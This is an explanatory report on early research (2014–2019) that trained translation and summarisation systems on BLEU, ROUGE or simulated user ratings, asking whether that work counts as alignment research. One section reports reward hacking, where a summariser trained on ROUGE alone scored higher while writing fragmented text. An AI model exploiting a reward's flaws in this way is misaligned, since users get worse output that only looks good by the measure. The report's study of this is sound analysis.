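# Was early research on feedback for machine translation and summarisation alignment work?

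## The question and the terms it needs

Machine translation uses computers to translate text from one language into another. Automatic summarisation turns a long document into a short one. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have mostly built both kinds of system from neural networks, which learn from examples such as a sentence paired with its human translation or an article paired with its human summary. Between 2014 and 2019, several groups instead let the system write its own translation or summary and obtained a judgement of it from a formula, a user's rating, or a person choosing between two versions. They then adjusted the network to make outputs with good scores more likely.

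That procedure resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. RLHF also turns people's judgements of outputs into a training signal, and it is commonly described as a way of aligning language models with what humans want. Readers who know RLHF will recognise most of its parts in the old translation papers. But those papers came from computational linguistics, where "alignment" meant something else. The researchers may have been doing alignment work early under another name, or later writers may have applied the label to their work. Both may be partly true, depending on what one means by "alignment". To decide, one needs to know how these systems learn and what the word could have meant at the time.

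### Learning from reference texts

A translation network takes a source sentence $x$ and assigns a probability to every possible output $y$. It builds that probability one word at a time, and each word depends on the source and on the words before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

A network with a vocabulary of 30,000 can produce $30{,}000^{100}$ different outputs of length 100, as Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, and only a few of them are valid sentences. The usual way to steer the network towards those few is to train it on reference texts, which are translations that people wrote. Training raises the probability of each reference, word by word. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.

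Maximum likelihood training needs a reference translation for every training sentence. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) describes the demand for large amounts of such data as a known bottleneck, and Kreutzer and colleagues explain that trained translators are expensive. Most sentences also have several good translations. Brown, Cocke and colleagues at IBM wrote in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990) that the choice among them is "largely a matter of taste", but maximum likelihood training favours whichever one the translator happened to write down.

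The standard automatic scores have the same weakness. BLEU, the usual score for translation, measures what share of the output's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in a human reference, and it penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, in its basic form measures what share of the reference's sequences occur in the output. Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat". The output "the cat lay on the mat" shares five of its six words and three of its five word pairs with the reference. The output "a cat was sitting on the rug" is arguably closer in meaning, but it shares only three of its seven words and one of its six pairs. Both scores use overlap as a stand-in for quality, and no person looks at the output.

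### Learning from a score

Feedback can also come without a reference translation, from a user who sees one translation and scores it. Machine-learning researchers call this bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit in a casino, because a gambler learns what the lever he pulled has paid but nothing about the other levers. This is the realistic case for a commercial translation service, since nobody expects its users to rate many versions of the same sentence. Maximum likelihood training cannot use this feedback because, as *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) notes, there is no correct translation available whose probability it could raise.

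Researchers can also imitate such a user with simulated feedback. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, computed BLEU against a reference hidden from the learning algorithm and gave the algorithm only the resulting number. The learning problem is the same as with a live user, although no user has rated anything.

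The training rule that copes with a bare score comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Its practitioners call the rule the policy gradient, "policy" being their word for whatever chooses the actions, in this case the translation network. The aim is to raise the expected reward, $E[R] = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,R(y)$. Nobody can add up $30{,}000^{100}$ terms. But because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient (the direction in which to change the network's parameters) is itself an average over the system's own outputs:

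$$\nabla E[R] = E\left[R\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

The system can sample one output, receive a reward for it, and adjust its parameters to make that output more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward.

The smallest example has two candidate translations, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards 0.2 and 0.8, so the expected reward is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. The network produces logits, raw scores that the softmax function turns into these probabilities. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the first candidate's logit is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.144. Because this is negative, training lowers that logit and makes the worse translation less likely. Updating both logits once with step size 1 lowers its probability from 0.6 to about 0.53 and raises the expected reward to about 0.48.

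The update from a single sample can differ widely from that average. If the system samples the first candidate, the update to its logit is 0.2 × 0.4 = +0.08, which makes the bad translation slightly *more* likely. If it samples the second, the update to the same logit is 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.48. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, the two updates average −0.144. The rule is right on average but quite often wrong on a given sentence, so it tends to need many samples. One common remedy, which Kreutzer and colleagues describe, is to subtract the average reward first. Subtracting 0.44 here makes both updates lower the first logit (by 0.096 and 0.216) and leaves their weighted average at −0.144.

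### Comparisons, and the RLHF recipe

Some groups asked people to compare two outputs instead of marking one. A comparison is not a number, so something has to convert it, and the usual converter is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives outputs $A$ and $B$ scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $A$ at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

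Scores of 1 and 0 give a probability of about 0.73, and so do scores of 11 and 10, because only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 0.5. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

With that, the RLHF recipe takes three steps:

1. Start from a model that already writes passable text, sample outputs from it, and ask people to judge them.
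2. Train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. If the judgements are comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula supplies the thing to fit.
3. Train the original model, typically by policy gradient, to score well on the reward model. Usually this comes with a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities far from where they started.

The reward model reduces the human effort needed, since it can score any number of new outputs that nobody has read. (The translation papers call it a reward estimator.) But it only estimates what people would think, and a network trained against it for long enough can find text that it overrates, which is one reason for the KL penalty. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the core of the recipe to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017.

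A paper can therefore include some parts of RLHF and lack others. For example, training a summariser by policy gradient with ROUGE as the reward covers much of step 3, but no human judges the summaries. A translation system that learns directly from user ratings does use human judgments, but it has no reward model.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

For translation researchers, "alignment" had a settled technical meaning unrelated to goals or values. Brown and colleagues introduced it in 1990. In the pair *Jean aime Marie* and *John loves Mary*, "John" aligns with *Jean* and "loves" with *aime*. In *Jean n'aime personne* and *John loves nobody*, the single word "nobody" aligns with both *n'* and *personne*. The IBM group needed the notion because they wanted to learn translation probabilities from the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which do not mark which sentences or words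 correspond. They used a statistical method based on sentence length to pair the sentences, and a second algorithm then had to infer the links between words. In 1993, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues defined an alignment formally, in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, as a set of connections between the words of two sentences. A sentence of $l$ words and a translation of $m$ words allow $2^{lm}$ such sets, which is 512 for *Jean aime Marie* and *John loves Mary*.

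That is word alignment, and this report uses the full term for it from here on. "Alignment" alone has its AI-safety meaning of making a system pursue what its designers or users intend.

The AI-safety sense has one early forerunner. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Schachter (2002) asked what it would take for a user to trust a technological artefact whose "value structure" differs from their own when delegating a task to it. That is very close to the modern idea, but the paper seems to have had little influence. A participant in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, counted 18 citations of it in its first two decades or so.

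The continuous history begins in late 2014. That November, according to the same discussion, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell used the phrase "the value alignment problem" in an online essay. The essay was certainly out by 8 December, when CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, published the notice *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). On 23 December the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, announced its research agenda in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In the agenda itself, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) define an "aligned" system as a "smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals".

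It is less clear who thought of the term first. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, another forum thread, one commenter recalls that Russell suggested it to MIRI in 2014, and adds that MIRI's drafts used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November. Another commenter asked Russell at an event and reports that he denied coining it. Both accounts are recollections posted on a forum, so they are limited evidence. They could both be true if Russell passed on a phrase he had heard elsewhere. Whoever is right, the drafts and the documents both point to the autumn of 2014.

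By June 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had defined the value alignment problem mathematically, as a game between a human and a robot. Both players are rewarded according to the human's reward function, but the robot does not know that function at the start and has to learn it, partly from what the human does and partly from being taught. This is much closer to learning from feedback than MIRI's agenda was.

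Even so, the word "alignment" spread slowly. According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, Christiano still preferred "AI control" in 2016, at least for the problem of keeping AI systems from competently pursuing the wrong thing. By the same account, the term began to spread quickly in 2018, when a newsletter adopted "AI alignment" in April and the Alignment Forum opened in July. Wikipedia's editors changed their heading from "motivation control" to "alignment" only in April 2020.

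A translation researcher who met the word "alignment" in 2016 already had a meaning for it from their own field, where it was 26 years old. The newer meaning had been public for less than two years, and they would have found it only by reading about existential risk, or about robots and game theory. Under Soares and Fallenstein's definition, no translation system of the time could be aligned or misaligned, because none was smarter than a human. Russell, however, wrote in his essay that people would have to solve the problem even for relatively unintelligent systems. How broadly the word should apply is a separate dispute.

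### Resemblance, influence and self-description

Someone who says that the translation work "was alignment research" might mean that it resembles RLHF, that it influenced RLHF, or that its authors thought of it as alignment. These claims of resemblance, influence and self-description need different evidence. Reading the methods is enough to establish resemblance. Establishing influence requires evidence such as citations, people who moved between groups, or testimony. Establishing self-description requires the authors' own words from the time.

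A strong resemblance between two groups' methods does not show that one influenced the other, because both may have drawn on the same earlier work. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (2017), which describes a competition among translation groups, cites Ronald Williams's 1992 article on gradient-following algorithms and the 1998 textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Anyone who starts from those two works and wants to train a text generator on scores may well end up with a policy gradient, and two groups can do so without having heard of each other.

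Relabelling means describing past work by a category that its authors did not apply to it at the time. A historian who says that Mendel studied genetics is relabelling, because the word was coined decades after his experiments. Relabelling can be harmless, but it misleads when readers conclude that the authors had the later category in mind.

Four checks bear on what the authors had in mind, and the same four apply to every group:

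- **The motive they state.** *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* gives the cost of human-made translations, and the attraction that lay users can provide the feedback. Sokolov and colleagues had in mind a user who personalises a translation system by rating it. That second motive is an awkward one to classify, because a system that learns what its user wants fits the broad definition of alignment rather well. The authors' word for it was personalisation.
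- **Who paid, and where the work appeared.** The acknowledgements of *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* list grants from the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research, and an Amazon Research Award. The first page of Soares and Fallenstein names MIRI as the supporter.
- **Whether they cite safety research.**
- **Whether they use "alignment" or "safety" in the AI sense.** A text search will not do, and word alignment is only part of the reason. Kreutzer and colleagues write of "safe exploration", and they mean trying out unfamiliar translations without giving users worse ones.

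Checks often find nothing, and that absence is stronger evidence in some places than in others. Authors generally have to thank their funders, so acknowledgements that list other sponsors but no safety organisation are decent evidence that none funded the work. The absence of a stated safety motive is weaker evidence, because authors don't have to give every reason for doing the work. A conference paper has a page limit and reviewers who want to hear about translation quality, so someone who privately worried about advanced AI could easily have left that out.

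If a paper from 2015 never uses "alignment" in the AI sense, that shows almost nothing, because hardly anyone did then. The same omission in a paper from 2019 shows somewhat more. If a group gives the same purpose in paper after paper, such as cheaper training data, it becomes hard to believe that safety was the real reason. But omission alone can't establish that the researchers had never heard of the alignment problem, or that they would object to the label now. To find that out, one has to ask them or find where they have written about it since.

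Influence is also hard to judge from citations. RLHF researchers may have read a translation paper they don't cite, or picked up its idea from a talk or from a colleague who had read it. They may also have added a citation after the work was done because a reviewer asked for it.

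## Training on automatic quality scores, 2015 to 2017

Between November 2015 and May 2017, five groups trained text generators to score higher on BLEU, ROUGE or a closely related metric. They worked at Facebook, at Tsinghua University and Baidu, in Montréal, at Google and at Salesforce. Unlike Sokolov and colleagues, they did not present the score as simulated user feedback. They computed it from reference texts and asked nobody for feedback during training. Their methods included most of the third step of the RLHF recipe, with a formula in place of the reward model.

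### Two faults in ordinary training

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described two faults of maximum likelihood training, and later papers mostly cite the same two. They called the first exposure bias. During training, the network predicts each word from the reference words before it. In use there is no reference, so it predicts from the words it has already generated. One bad word puts it in a situation that did not occur in training, and errors then accumulate.

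An earlier remedy, Data as Demonstrator, sometimes fed the network its own words during training but kept the reference's next word as the target. Ranzato and colleagues show how this can go wrong. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk", the next target is the fifth word, "walk", so the network learns to write "walk" twice.

The second fault is a mismatch between training and testing. Maximum likelihood training optimises prediction of the next word, whereas researchers judge the finished system by BLEU or ROUGE, which score whole outputs. Ordinary training cannot use those scores directly, because it relies on calculating how a tiny change in the network's parameters would change the score, and a count of matching words has no such derivative. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) add that maximum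 likelihood training never shows the network a wrong translation, so the network does not learn that some wrong translations are better than others.

The policy gradient deals with both faults, since the network trains on its own outputs and the reward can be any number at all.

### How MIXER works

On its own, though, the policy gradient failed. Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE, Williams's 1992 version of it, to converge in a reasonable time. An untrained network choosing among some 10,000 words will hardly ever stumble on a sentence worth rewarding. Their algorithm, MIXER, therefore starts with a competent network and lets the reward take over gradually, from the end of the sentence backwards. (The name stands for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce, and cross-entropy is the quantity that maximum likelihood training minimises.) For translation it went like this:

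1. Train the network on reference translations for 25 passes through the data.
2. For the next five passes, keep maximum likelihood training for all but the last three words of each sentence. The network samples those three words itself.
3. Compute BLEU for the finished sentence, subtract the score that a small predictor expected, and apply the policy gradient to the sampled words.
4. Move the boundary three words towards the start of the sentence and train for another five passes. Repeat until the network writes the whole sentence itself.

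The gradual handover mattered. Mixing the two kinds of training without it was not enough to get learning started.

MIXER raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on German–English subtitles of TED talks. It also raised ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs, from 13.01 to 16.22 on the summarisation task of writing a headline from the first sentence of a news story.

The headline experiment also tested networks on a score other than the one they had been trained on. The network with ordinary training scored 8.16 on BLEU, and the one that MIXER had trained on BLEU scored 9.32. The one that MIXER had trained on ROUGE scored 5.80, worse than the network with ordinary training. The opposite swap did no such harm, as training on BLEU raised ROUGE-2 to 15.1. Ranzato and colleagues took this to show the importance of training on the score used at test time. It could also mean that part of the gain was in the score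 and not in the quality of the headlines. The experiment had no human readers, so its results cannot settle this.

### Minimum risk training and the critic

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) proposed nearly the same method a month later in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*. They define risk as the expected loss over the network's possible translations. The loss is typically negative BLEU, so lowering the risk is the same as raising the expected reward. In their example, three candidate translations have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. If it instead puts most of the probability on the best candidate, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the risk falls to −0.83.

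Minimum risk training draws up to 100 samples per sentence, whereas MIXER draws one. It adds the reference translation to the samples, rescales the probabilities to sum to one over this set, and computes the risk over the same set. On Chinese–English test sets, it raised BLEU by as much as 7.2 points over maximum likelihood training. The gains were about 1.4 points for English–French and 1.6 for English–German.

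Shen and colleagues trace their method to work on older, statistical translation systems, particularly Franz Och's minimum error rate training of 2003. Translation researchers had therefore been tuning systems directly on evaluation scores for twelve years before anyone trained a neural network this way end to end. They did not need to borrow the idea from another field, although the REINFORCE algorithm used in MIXER came from reinforcement learning.

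A single score for a whole sentence does not show which words raised or lowered it. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained a second network, the critic, to predict the final score for every possible next word, which gives the translation network (the "actor") a signal at each step. On English–French, this raised BLEU from 29.33 to 30.85 when the system took the most likely word each time. With beam search, which tracks several partial translations at once, the gain fell to 0.4 points.

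The critic looks a lot like a reward model, but it predicts BLEU instead of human judgements and takes the reference translation as an input.

The critic more closely resembles a reward model in one weakness. It sometimes gave very high values to words that the translation network almost never chose. These errors distorted the training signal and could make training diverge, so Bahdanau and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the critic's predictions towards their average. They list the problem among their "optimization issues".

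### When the score rose and readers disagreed

Higher scores did sometimes mean better text. Shen and colleagues gave two evaluators 100 Chinese sentences with translations from both training methods, without saying which was which. Both evaluators preferred minimum risk training for slightly more than half of the sentences and maximum likelihood for a little under a quarter. The test was small, but the two evaluators agreed closely, and minimum risk training had also raised BLEU by a large margin.

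Google's test had a different result. Wu and colleagues first trained their system by maximum likelihood, then refined it with the policy gradient, keeping a small share of the original objective. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, they used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU is the number of matching word sequences as a share of those in the output or of those in the reference, whichever share is smaller. For English–French, refinement raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16, then a record. Human raters scored 500 examples from 0 to 6, giving the unrefined system an average of 4.46 and the refined one 4.44.

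A drop of 0.02 is too small to show harm, but the lack of improvement needs explaining. Wu and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain may have been too slight for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it. Their other figures allow a rough check of the second reason. The older phrase-based system scored 37.0 BLEU and 3.87 with the raters, so moving to the neural system raised ratings by about 0.18 points per BLEU point. At that rate, refinement should have added about 0.14 rating points. It is unclear whether 500 examples could reveal so small a difference, so the result is evidence against the reward but not proof that it failed. Because of the result, Google doubted whether refinement improved translations or only BLEU, and left it out of its experiments on production data.

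The clearest case is a summariser from Salesforce. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network on news articles by maximum likelihood, then continued training it in two ways, with ROUGE alone as the reward and with a mixture of ROUGE and maximum likelihood. For 100 test articles, five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
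|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The network with the best ROUGE score wrote by far the least readable summaries. One of them, about a Formula 1 race, starts well enough but breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the maximum likelihood summary of the same article scored 41.58. The fragments lowered the score little because ROUGE doesn't measure whether sentences are complete. The paper's abstract is misleading. It reports the score of 41.16 and then says that human evaluation favoured "our model", but the raters preferred the mixture and liked the network that scored 41.16 least.

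Paulus and colleagues warned that one can "game" such metrics without making a summary more readable, and concluded that ROUGE has shortcomings and should not be a summariser's only objective. They used the mixture to address this, since its maximum likelihood part keeps the network close to text that people might write. The KL penalty in RLHF serves a similar purpose, although it measures distance from the starting model instead of from reference texts.

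A safety researcher would now call this reward hacking, meaning that a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward. Both descriptions fit the same numbers, but they differ on where the fault lies. If ROUGE is a weak metric, the answer is to find a better one or add a second objective, which is a task for people who evaluate summaries. On the safety reading, ROUGE is just one example, because any reward that stands in for what people want will have gaps, and stronger optimisation will tend to find them. A better metric therefore only postpones the problem. Paulus and colleagues had the evidence for that wider claim but did not make it. Neither did Wu and colleagues, who wrote only of a "possible mismatch" between BLEU and real quality. The metric-centred view has lasted in translation research. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), for example, uses minimum risk training to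 analyse automatic metrics.

### Did the reward do the work?

All of this assumes that the network was learning from its reward. Leshem Choshen and colleagues challenged that in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019). They suspected that gains credited to the reward might come from a change in the shape of the network's probability distribution. In the two-candidate example earlier, sampling the worse translation still made it slightly more likely, because its reward was low but positive. A network mostly samples translations to which it already gives high probability, so training can make those translations even more likely, largely regardless of what the reward measures. Bahdanau and colleagues had seen their network's choices become almost deterministic, at which point learning stalls.

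In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Samuel Kiegeland and Julia Kreutzer disputed this diagnosis and defended the role of the reward. Kreutzer had reason to care because she had worked on translation from human feedback. If the reward hardly matters, collecting human ratings to use as rewards wastes the raters' time. Training on automatic scores would also resemble RLHF only in procedure, since the networks would not have learned what the score measured.

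The earlier experiments give the defence some support. When Ranzato and colleagues trained on ROUGE instead of BLEU, ROUGE scores were higher and BLEU scores were much lower. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence, so they switched to ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest shared sequence. If the reward had no effect, changing it should not have changed the results in such specific ways. But these comparisons don't show how much of any particular gain came from the reward, and a good part of it may have come from something else.

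Not everyone found the gains worthwhile. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) called the approach effective but unstable, and reported a record score on one Chinese–English benchmark. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) judged it difficult to improve stronger, more recent systems this way.

### Motives, money and vocabulary

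The stated aim of all five papers is to fix the faults of maximum likelihood training and produce better output, usually measured by the standard scores. None presents the work as a way to make AI systems safe or controllable.

AI safety funders did not pay for this work either. Ranzato and colleagues all worked at Facebook AI Research, Paulus and colleagues at Salesforce, and Wu and colleagues at Google. No outside funder is acknowledged in these three papers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge Chinese state research programmes and Singapore's National Research Foundation, and two of them did the work while visiting Baidu. Bahdanau and colleagues list Canadian public funders, a European project and Samsung.

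The reference lists of the Facebook, Tsinghua–Baidu and Salesforce papers contain no safety research, and the other two papers discuss none when describing related work. The nearest thing to a link is that Bahdanau and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Russell wrote about value alignment in 2014, but they cite the 1999 paper for a technical result on reward shaping, which let them give BLEU rewards word by word without changing which translation is best.

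The word "align" appears in several senses. Wu and colleagues use it for word alignment and for how they connect the layers of their network. Ranzato and colleagues use it when discussing target words that no longer line up with the sentence the network has generated. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes MIXER as "aligning training and testing objective". This sounds close to the safety sense, but the objective is BLEU, which none of these researchers thought was what users ultimately wanted.

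These ideas could plausibly have reached OpenAI, which made RLHF famous, through two co-authors. Wojciech Zaremba, who co-wrote the MIXER paper, helped found OpenAI in December 2015, the month after the paper appeared. Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the actor-critic paper, later worked on RLHF there. But both could have gone to OpenAI without bringing this method with them, and the citations in OpenAI's own papers are better evidence of influence.

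## Translation from simulated ratings, 2014 to 2017

Researchers at Heidelberg University and the University of Maryland also computed BLEU from reference translations, but they used it to simulate a person's rating. They wanted to find out whether a translation system could learn from users who only rate its translations. The two groups cited each other, and in 2017 Maryland entered a competition that Heidelberg had organised with Amazon.

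### Heidelberg's learning loop

The Heidelberg work began with feedback from a database. In 2014 Stefan Riezler and two colleagues published a method called response-based learning, which Sokolov and colleagues describe briefly. A system translates a question meant for a database, and a parser turns the translation into a formal query. If the database can execute the query, the system trains on the translation as it would on any other reference.

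Sokolov and colleagues then did without the reference. They presented their method, bandit structured prediction, at a translation conference in 2015. ("Structured prediction" covers any task whose output has many parts, such as a sentence.) Their system was an older statistical one, not a neural network. It describes each candidate translation by 15 numbers called features, one of which reflects how probable the text is under a language model. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and candidates with higher totals are more probable. Learning means adjusting the weights:

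1. Take a source sentence and a list of 5,000 candidate translations.
2. Average the features over the candidates, weighting each candidate by its current probability.
3. Sample one candidate according to the same probabilities.
4. Obtain a loss for it between 0 and 1. A user would supply this number in practice, and in the experiment it was 1 minus BLEU.
5. Adjust the weights to make candidates like the sampled one less probable, by an amount proportional to the loss.

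In symbols, step 5 is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma\,\Delta(\tilde y)\left(\phi(x,\tilde y) - E[\phi(x,y)]\right)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $\phi$ for the features, $\Delta$ for the loss and $\gamma$ for the step size. In this kind of model the bracket equals $\nabla \log p(\tilde y \mid x)$, so the rule is the policy gradient with a loss in place of a reward. A perfect translation has a loss of 0 and leaves the weights alone.

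The experiment adapted a French–English system from parliamentary speeches to news commentary. BLEU rose from 25.79 to 27.05, closing a little under half of the gap to the 28.54 scored by a system tuned on news references. Sokolov and colleagues had warned that learning from ratings could not be expected to beat learning from references, and that their method was for situations where no references were available. But training made 100 passes over 43,194 sentences, or about 4.3 million ratings, which is more than any single user would give.

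### The debt to advertising

The imagined user was modelled on someone looking at an advertisement on a website. The website chooses an ad for each visitor and learns only whether the visitor clicked on that ad. It can show the ad with the best record so far, which is called exploitation, or try a new one to learn its click rate, which is called exploration. In the Heidelberg version, the source sentence replaces the visitor and the web page, the candidate translations replace the ads, and the rating replaces the click. The sampling in step 3 is the exploration.

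*A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* extends the analogy to users who don't rate anything. A service could treat copying a translation as a good sign and correcting it as a bad sign.

The analogy is limited because most bandit algorithms choose from a fixed set of options, such as ads that a website can show thousands of times, while a translation system hardly ever produces the same sentence twice. The Heidelberg researchers' main technical problem was adapting the algorithms to this enormous set of outputs. Using features helped, because a weight learned on one sentence also applies to the next.

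Other researchers also tried translation with minimal feedback. Sokolov and colleagues cite a 2014 article by Saluja and Zhang on learning from yes-or-no judgements.

### Comparisons and neural networks

In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) used a simulated user that indicated which of two translations was better instead of scoring them. They argued that people find comparing translations easier than giving a number, citing L. L. Thurstone's "law of comparative judgement" from 1927. The system drew one translation from its normal probabilities and the other from reversed ones, which favour translations it would usually reject. Its weights changed only when the second translation had the higher BLEU score, contradicting the system's own ranking.

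With such comparisons, the French–English system reached its best result after 115,000 steps, rather than the 370,000 it needed with scores. It also ended slightly higher, at 27.3 BLEU against 26.7, from a starting point of 26.5. The comparisons look a lot like those in RLHF, but the system updated its weights directly from each one, without a reward model.

In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Julia Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler applied both kinds of feedback to a neural network. They first trained it on parliamentary text by maximum likelihood, then adapted it to new material with scores from Google's GLEU. BLEU rose by up to 4.08 points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks. The older kind of system had gained at most 0.82 on the news data. About one point of the gain came from subtracting the average reward.

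Comparisons now did worse than scores, adding at most 1.79 points on news and making no significant difference on TED talks. Their advantage from 2016 did not carry over to neural networks, so these experiments give no general reason to prefer comparisons.

Learning from scores also preserved more of what the network could already do. The score-trained network that did best on news still scored 29.9 BLEU on parliamentary text, down from 31.8, while training on news references lowered the score to 27.1. The score-based training did not use a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler called the effect useful for "conservative domain adaptation", where performance on the old material still matters.

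### Learning from logs

A company might not want to run this loop, because exploration means showing customers translations that the system ranks below its top choice. In *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, Lawrence (2017) adds that learning during use slows the service down and that companies want to test an update before customers see it. But commercial services keep records of what they translated and how users reacted.

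Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, trained a new system on simulated records of this kind. The learning is "counterfactual" because it estimates how users would have rated a system that was not in use when the records were made. Advertising researchers had already made such estimates from click logs. They usually multiplied each logged reward by the new system's probability of producing that output, divided by the old system's probability, to correct for outputs that the old system favoured. But this method works only if the old system sometimes chose at random, and a cautious translation service always shows its top candidate.

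Lawrence and colleagues argued that the variety of the input makes up for this. The same phrase appears in different sentences and gets different translations, so the log contains some unplanned exploration. Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li had observed the same with ads in 2011, where the variety came from visitors and pages.

A simple objective still teaches the system to keep bad translations. Suppose the log contains translations of two sentences, with rewards of 0.1 and 0.8, and the new system gives those translations probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. Maximising $(0.1p_1 + 0.8p_2)/2$ pushes both probabilities to 1. Dividing by the total probability instead gives $(0.1p_1 + 0.8p_2)/(p_1 + p_2)$, which is 0.45 when both probabilities are 1 and approaches 0.8 as $p_1$ falls to zero. Maximising this makes the system drop the bad translation, but gives it no information about what to replace it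 with.

To supply that information, Lawrence and colleagues trained what they called a "regression-based reward model". It was a random forest, a set of ten decision trees, that predicted a translation's BLEU score from its features. With rewards in place of their losses, the simpler of their two objectives is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\left[(r_t - \hat r_t)\,\bar\pi(y_t \mid x_t) + \sum_{y}\hat r(x_t,y)\,\pi(y \mid x_t)\right]$$

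Here $r_t$ is the logged reward, $\hat r$ the predicted reward, $\pi$ the new system's probability and $\bar\pi$ that probability after the division above. The inner sum credits any candidate with a high predicted reward, even if the old system never showed it. The first term corrects the prediction where the log has a real score.

On German–English TED talks, division alone gained 0.67 BLEU. Adding the reward model raised the gain to 1.41, and rescaling its predictions raised it to 2.02. On French–English news the corresponding gains were 0.94, 1.05 and 1.13, so the reward model helped much less there. Its predictions for individual translations were also inaccurate. On TED talks they were off by 15 BLEU points on average, although the errors largely cancelled out over the whole corpus.

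This is the closest either group came to the RLHF recipe before 2018. The system learned partly from a reward model's scores for translations that had no rating, but the reward model imitated BLEU rather than human judgement. Lawrence and colleagues also credit a different source for the design, a 2011 method by Miroslav Dudík, John Langford and Lihong Li for evaluating decisions from logged data.

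### The 2017 shared task

*A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* describes a competition in which a service hosted by Amazon sent out German product descriptions one at a time. A competitor's system returned an English translation and received a BLEU score for it, but could not try a second translation of the same sentence. The full run had 1,297,974 sentences.

The hidden references were translations that Amazon's editors had revised to suit shoppers. Many were far from literal, so a simulated rater that relies on such references sometimes marks down the better translation. About half of the data came from edited English–German translations, with the direction reversed. One German phrase, meaning "for strong, shiny nails", had the reference "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine". The literal translation is better English but shares only two words with the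 reference.

The organisers added up each system's scores over the full run:

| System | Total score |
|---|---|
| Copying the German text | 64,482 |
| Heidelberg's neural network, no learning | 222,066 |
| Older statistical system, no learning | 229,622 |
| Heidelberg's neural network, learning from scores | 237,663 |
| Maryland's network with selected training data | 248,333 |
| Neural network trained on the references | 780,580 |

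Heidelberg's network improved by learning from feedback, but the winning system, Maryland's, hardly learned from it. Before the run, Maryland had picked training data that resembled the product descriptions. None of the older statistical systems that learned during the run beat the one that stayed fixed. The last row shows how much the systems still had to learn after training on the scores.

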